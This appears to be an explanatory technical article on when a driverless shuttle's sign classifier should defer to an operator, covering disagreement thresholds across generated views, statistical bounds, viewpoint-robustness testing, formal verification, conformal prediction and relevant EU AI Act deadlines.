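If a wrong label is 100 times as harmful as a stop, the limit is 1%. A classifier can be consistently wrong, so the share of views that disagree does not equal p. The developer therefore needs past pictures with known labels to measure how often the classifier was wrong at each level of disagreement. The table gives invented results for 10,000 pictures with 20 views each.

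| Views that disagree with the label | Pictures | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 1 or 2 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 3 to 5 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 6 or more | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The next table gives the total penalty for each of five rules. Each deferral counts as 1, and each action on a wrong label counts as 20, 100 or 5,000 in the last three columns, respectively.

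| Defer if | Deferrals | Wrong labels acted on | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 view disagrees | 1,000 | 9 | 1,180 | 1,900 | 46,000 |
| at least 3 disagree | 400 | 21 | 820 | 2,500 | 105,400 |
| at least 6 disagree | 150 | 46 | 1,070 | 4,750 | 230,150 |
| never | 0 | 106 | 2,120 | 10,600 | 530,000 |
| always | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

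If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the shuttle should defer as soon as one view disagrees, even though 903 of the 1,000 stops are unnecessary. If it is 20 times as bad, the shuttle should wait until three views disagree. If it is 5,000 times as bad, the shuttle should stop at every junction, which makes the classifier useless. It has to stop everywhere because the views are unanimous for nine of the wrong labels, so no threshold on disagreement can catch them. Such errors can be common. In the Wellington study, most of the wrong labels on ImageNetVid-Robust were also the most common label for their scene.

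Nine errors in 9,000 pictures are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.19%. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, which falls inside that interval, so these data can't show whether the shuttle should trust unanimous views. The developer would also have to repeat the test after any change to the generator, the classifier or the range of camera movements, because each changes what a given level of disagreement means.

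### What unanimous views prove

In the table, disagreement is only a warning sign, and 20 views may be enough for that. A developer who wants to claim that the classifier's answer is stable needs many more. Suppose each view independently has a probability d of disagreeing with the original label. All n views then agree with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of d at which this probability falls to 5%:

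d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unanimous views | 95% upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A classifier that changes its answer in one view out of seven could therefore still give the same answer on twenty views. Bounding the rate of disagreement at a small value d takes about 3/d views, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 views if they all agree, and about 4,740 if one disagrees.

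Views that share a cause of error provide less evidence than independent views. Suppose the generator draws four versions of the part of the sign hidden by a branch, and renders each version from five camera positions. If the label depends only on the hidden part, the extra camera positions add no information. The 20 views then count as four independent views, and the upper bound is 53%.

Rendering more views may also take too long for a moving vehicle. SHARP, the network that turns a photograph into a scene of coloured blobs, renders about 100 views per second, so 2,995 views take 30 seconds. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 250 metres in that time. Twenty views take about 1.2 seconds, including up to a second to build the scene, and the shuttle travels 10 metres in that time. An ordinary video camera would take 36 real pictures over the same stretch of road.

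### When the generator and the classifier share a blind spot

Even 2,995 independent views bound only how often the label changes in pictures that this generator draws. Suppose 1% of the real conditions at the junction are of a kind it never produces, such as low sun behind the sign. Unanimous views then limit disagreement to 0.1% in the other 99% of conditions, but the classifier could fail every time in the missing 1%. The overall bound is

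0.99 × 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%

and further generated views can never bring it below 1%. Nor does the software know that the missing share is 1%. Someone has to estimate it from real pictures.

Rare objects are a particular problem. Road workers may clip a temporary stop sign over the permanent sign. If no training picture shows this, the generator may complete a half-hidden temporary sign as an ordinary priority sign in every sample. A classifier trained on similar pictures will then give all 20 samples the same label. The shuttle treats this agreement as a reason to drive on, even though it comes from a gap in both models' training data. A generator trained on other data may have different gaps, but only real pictures of unusual signs can show whether it does.

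### Another picture or another sensor

The shuttle has alternatives that do not depend on imagined views.

| Method | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Second real picture | a new observation of the actual sign | the same error does not usually recur |
| Another sensor or a map | a separate source of evidence | few causes of error affect both |
| Worst-case viewpoint search | examples of failures | generated failures also occur in reality |
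| Certified robustness to camera motion | proof for every movement in a stated range | the model of the scene and camera is right |
| Conformal prediction | a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate | new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures |

A second picture is worth taking if errors seldom repeat. Consider the group in which one or two views disagree, where 2% of labels are wrong. At the cost ratio of 100, acting costs 2 on average and deferring costs 1. Suppose that slowing down for another picture costs 0.1, that a correct label stays the same 95% of the time, and that a wrong label recurs in a share r of cases. The shuttle acts if the two labels match and defers if they don't. The expected cost is then

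0.1 + 2r + 0.049 + 0.02(1 − r)

where 2r is the cost of acting on repeated errors, and the last two terms are the cost of deferring after the label changes. With r = 0.25 the total is 0.66, which is cheaper than deferring at once. With r = 0.5 it is 1.16, and the shuttle should call the operator immediately. The two choices cost the same at r = 0.42.

A classifier that misreads a road sign will often misread it again in a frame taken a thirtieth of a second later. A picture taken 10 metres further down the road should repeat fewer errors, because it shows the sign larger and from another angle. Unlike a generated scene, a real picture also needs no assumptions about what the camera failed to see. A hospital may not be able to take another picture, because a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and the patient in an archived scan may have since recovered or died.

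A second source of evidence helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose the camera and a digital map each give the wrong sign at 1% of junctions. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.01% of junctions. But roadworks can introduce an unfamiliar temporary sign that the camera misreads and the map doesn't show. If the map is wrong at 10% of the junctions where the camera is wrong, both are wrong at 0.1% of junctions, ten times as often as with independent errors.

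### Searching for the worst view

Software can search for the view most likely to fool the classifier instead of drawing typical views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, using 1,000 computer-made objects stored as radiance fields. Their program tries camera positions, measures the classifier's performance at each, and shifts towards those with the worst results. It tracks up to 15 clusters of bad positions at once, since one object may have several. The search takes three minutes per object, compared with eight hours for an earlier method.

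ResNet-50 was right on 85.6% of ordinary photographs and 9.0% of the worst views. The accuracy of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, fell from 92.9% to 29.1%. The search for these views allowed the camera to go all the way around the object and far above it, so these figures don't measure how often a normally mounted camera would capture such a view.

The researchers then trained the classifiers further on the bad views they had found. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50.

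| Test pictures | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Rendered worst views | 9.0 | 59.6 |
| Real frames from CO3D | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Real frames of cameras from Objectron | 81.4 | 86.9 |
| Real frames of chairs from Objectron | 38.8 | 39.8 |

Accuracy rose by 51 points on rendered views but by only one to six points on real frames. The real frames are not worst cases, so there were fewer errors to correct, but accuracy on the chairs could still have risen much further. A developer who tested only on rendered views would greatly overestimate the benefit on real frames.

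That search needs many pictures of each object. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, start from one photograph, as the shuttle would have to:

1. A program cuts out the main object, and an image generator fills in the background behind it.
2. A reconstruction network turns the object into a three-dimensional model.
3. Software turns, shifts and rescales the model. Six numbers describe the change.
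4. Another generator puts the object back into the picture and adds suitable shadows.
5. A search program keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct label, provided that a separate network rates the picture as natural.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat 15 times. The procedure takes about 17 minutes of computing per photograph, so it is suitable for testing before deployment but too slow for real-time decisions, such as those made at a junction.

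OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classified 98.0% of the original photographs correctly, 62.6% after random changes and 18.0% after the worst changes. Some of this drop may be due to flaws in the generated pictures. Even with the naturalness check, GPT-4o rated them about 2.5 out of 5 on average for both realism and physical plausibility.

To find out how many of the failures were real, the researchers photographed 12 household and traffic objects, searched for poses that caused misclassification, and then filmed the actual objects in those poses. OpenCLIP correctly labelled all of the normal photographs, none of the generated images, and 51.3% of the 3,807 real video frames. The search therefore found real weaknesses but overestimated the failure rate, at 100% instead of about 49%. The researchers attribute the overestimate mainly to differences between real and generated images and to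 small errors in camera settings.

Failures often carried over to other models. Worst-case pictures made to fool OpenCLIP also lowered the accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model from another developer, from 95.3% to 34.0%. Ruan and Liu's group suspect that training collections contain too few unusual poses. A shuttle that uses two such models to check each other would therefore have less protection than one would expect from their separate error rates. The worst-case pictures had a less specific effect on GPT-4o, a large model from 2024. They lowered its accuracy on questions about pictures from 75.4% to 50.3%, but random changes alone lowered it to 56.3%.

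### Proving that a camera movement cannot change the label

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no camera movement within a stated range changes the label. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for flat surfaces, such as road signs and runways, by using an exact formula for how a flat surface looks from another position. In compact form, a point x in the first picture moves to Hx in the second, with

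H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K describes the lens, R the camera's rotation, t its shift in position, n the direction the surface faces, and d the surface's distance. The calculation uses no image generator or depth map.

As the camera turns, each pixel changes brightness along a curve that can go from black to white to grey. The software encloses this curve between straight lines, which a verification program can follow through the network. Checking sample angles is not enough, because the curve could cross a line between them. The software therefore also calculates the fastest rate L at which the value can change. Over an interval of width w with end values a and b, the value can't exceed

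(a + b)/2 + L·w/2

If the value is 0.2 at one angle and 0.3 at an angle 0.1 degrees away, and L is 2 per degree, the value cannot exceed 0.35 between them. The software splits the interval until the bound is tight enough, then moves the lines outwards so that they certainly enclose the curve.

The resulting proof covers every angle in the range, which sampling cannot do. But the method proves robustness for few pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it certified 76% of pictures for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees, and none for up to 10. For a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, it certified 16% of pictures for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1 degree. An uncertified picture may still be robust, because the lines around each pixel also allow pictures that no camera movement would produce.

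On road signs, which the shuttle has to classify, the method certified nothing for turns of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre. The test used 100 pictures and six kinds of movement, and 178 runs timed out. Verification took an average of 89 minutes on a laptop. The networks came from a verification contest and were already known to be fragile under simpler changes, so the result is weak evidence about the best sign classifiers. Durand and colleagues also had not trained the runway classifier for robustness, which might raise its figures.

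The formula leaves out parallax, so it does not cover a branch sliding across the sign as the shuttle moves. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) accounts for depth by starting from a scene made of Gaussians, the soft-edged blobs that SHARP also produces. It computes a set containing every image of the scene from a continuous range of camera positions. In principle, this could replace thousands of sampled views with a proof. But the proof would apply only to the generated scene, which might have the wrong sign behind the branch.

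Ruan and Dong's team offer a weaker certificate that scales to larger networks. They average a classifier's output over small random camera movements around a radiance field and calculate how far the camera can move before the averaged label might change. They certified 41% of test cases for ResNet-50, and 77% after training on bad views. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier rather than the original, and it depends on the radiance field rendering the object correctly.

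### A set of labels with a known error rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct one, rather than testing whether the label would change. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the following procedure for an allowed error rate α.

1. Collect n labelled pictures that played no part in training. These are the calibration pictures.
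2. For each picture, add up the classifier's scores for all labels ranked above the correct one, plus a random fraction of the correct label's own score. The total is high when the classifier ranks the correct label low.
3. Sort the totals and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, calculate the same total for every possible label and keep those below the threshold.

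With 999 calibration pictures and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th lowest total. If the new picture comes from the same source, the total for its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when placed among the calibration totals, so it has a 99% chance of being in the lowest 990. The rank test for generators uses the same reasoning. The reasoning holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

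If the shuttle drove on only when "priority road" was the only label in the set, it would drive on wrongly at no more than 1% of all the junctions it meets. But if that happened at only one junction in five, all the errors could fall at those junctions, and up to 5% of the decisions to drive on could be wrong.

Sets can also be too large to use. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the sets contained an average of 2.5 labels at 90% coverage, 5.6 at 95% and 37.8 at 99%. Shanmugam's group reduced these averages to 2.3, 4.9 and 31.2 by combining the classifier's outputs on 12 kinds of altered copies of each image, using weights learned from separate labelled images. The group also cites evidence that large sets make people's decisions worse.

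Generated views could play the same role as the altered copies, and this may be their safest use in a live system. The guarantee holds even if the views are unrealistic, as long as the software treats calibration pictures and new pictures in exactly the same way. A poor generator then makes the sets larger but doesn't make them wrong more often. Shanmugam and colleagues tested only flat alterations, so it isn't yet known whether views with real depth would shrink the sets further.

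The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration pictures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A shuttle calibrated in summer loses the guarantee when it snows. Thirty frames from one approach to a junction are not 30 exchangeable pictures either, because they show the same sign in the same light. Shanmugam's group report that their smaller sets lost no coverage relative to the unmodified method on artificially corrupted pictures, but this does not guarantee that either method would still reach 99% coverage in snow.

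### Finding failures and ruling them out

The case for using generated scenes is stronger in testing before deployment. If the classifier labels one generated view of a stop sign "priority road", engineers can photograph a real sign at that angle and test the classifier on the photograph. This takes an afternoon at most, and if the classifier gets the photograph wrong too, they have found a real fault, whether or not the generator produces such views in the right proportions.

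Ruling out failures requires much more, because the generator has to cover every condition that matters and its pictures must not be easier for the classifier than real ones. Estimating a failure rate also requires the generator to produce those conditions as often as they occur on the road. In the experiment with the 12 objects, about half of the real frames confirmed the weakness, so the search is good for finding possible failures, but its failure rate was off by a factor of two. A search for the worst case is also the wrong way to estimate a rate, since by design it ignores how common each view is.

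Developers of driverless cars already use generated scenes in this way. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for several car cameras at once and lets engineers control the weather, road layout and other traffic. Waymo's World Model (2026) also generates matching laser measurements and can show events that test cars almost never meet, such as a tornado. These tests run offline, so a scene can take minutes to generate. They usually examine how a whole vehicle behaves rather than how often one classifier changes its label. Passing every simulated test also has the same limits as 20 unanimous views.

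### What standards and law ask for

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and classifier misread a sign. Developers following it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Generated scenes are well suited to finding unknown conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles, including the data used to develop it and the argument that it is safe. Neither document sets a permitted rate of disagreement between views.

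Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy. The article gives no general figure for what is appropriate. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and stopping the shuttle and calling an operator would be such a plan.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a diagnostic classifier sold in July 2028 could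 remain exempt for years. De Smedt's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) adds that the political agreement behind the amendment lets equivalent product rules, such as those for medical devices, take precedence over the Act's requirements where they already apply.

The 2028 date applies to products in section A of the Act's Annex I, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies, but the shuttle is a motor vehicle, and motor vehicles are in section B. The Act affects them indirectly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. For vehicles, the Commission does this when it writes their approval rules.

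### Could scene uncertainty work like sensor error?

Engineers can build safe machines with inaccurate sensors because they know how the sensors' errors are distributed, often as a bell curve. Tsuei and colleagues hope that engineers will one day understand a classifier's scene uncertainty well enough to design around it in the same way.

Averaging reduces independent sensor errors. If a laser rangefinder has a standard error of 5 cm, the mean of 25 readings has a standard error of 1 cm. Combining labels from more views, however, can make a system more confident in a wrong answer. If a classifier reads a certain stop sign as "priority road" in 60% of views, the majority label from 101 independent views is wrong 98% of the time.

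A sensor's error also has to be fairly predictable from one place to the next. In the Wellington experiments, most scenes had no disagreement and a few had a great deal, so the distribution was nothing like a bell curve. Average disagreement was about seven times as high on new photographs as on Objectron's videos of the same kinds of object, so a data sheet based on the videos would have been badly wrong for the photographs. Engineers get a sensor's error distribution by comparing its readings with known values, whereas the distribution from generated views comes from another network.

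The analogy is closer for tasks with numerical answers. Tsuei and colleagues suggest extending scene uncertainty to object detection, where a network draws a box around each object. The position of each box edge is measured in pixels, so its errors can partly cancel between views.

The choice between generated scenes and real pictures is also closer where conditions repeat. A shuttle on a fixed route passes the same sign many times. At 20 passes a day, it would collect 2,995 real pictures in about 150 days. Because the operator knows what the sign is, those pictures would show how often the classifier's label is wrong as well as how often it changes. Passes on the same foggy morning would add less information than passes on different days.
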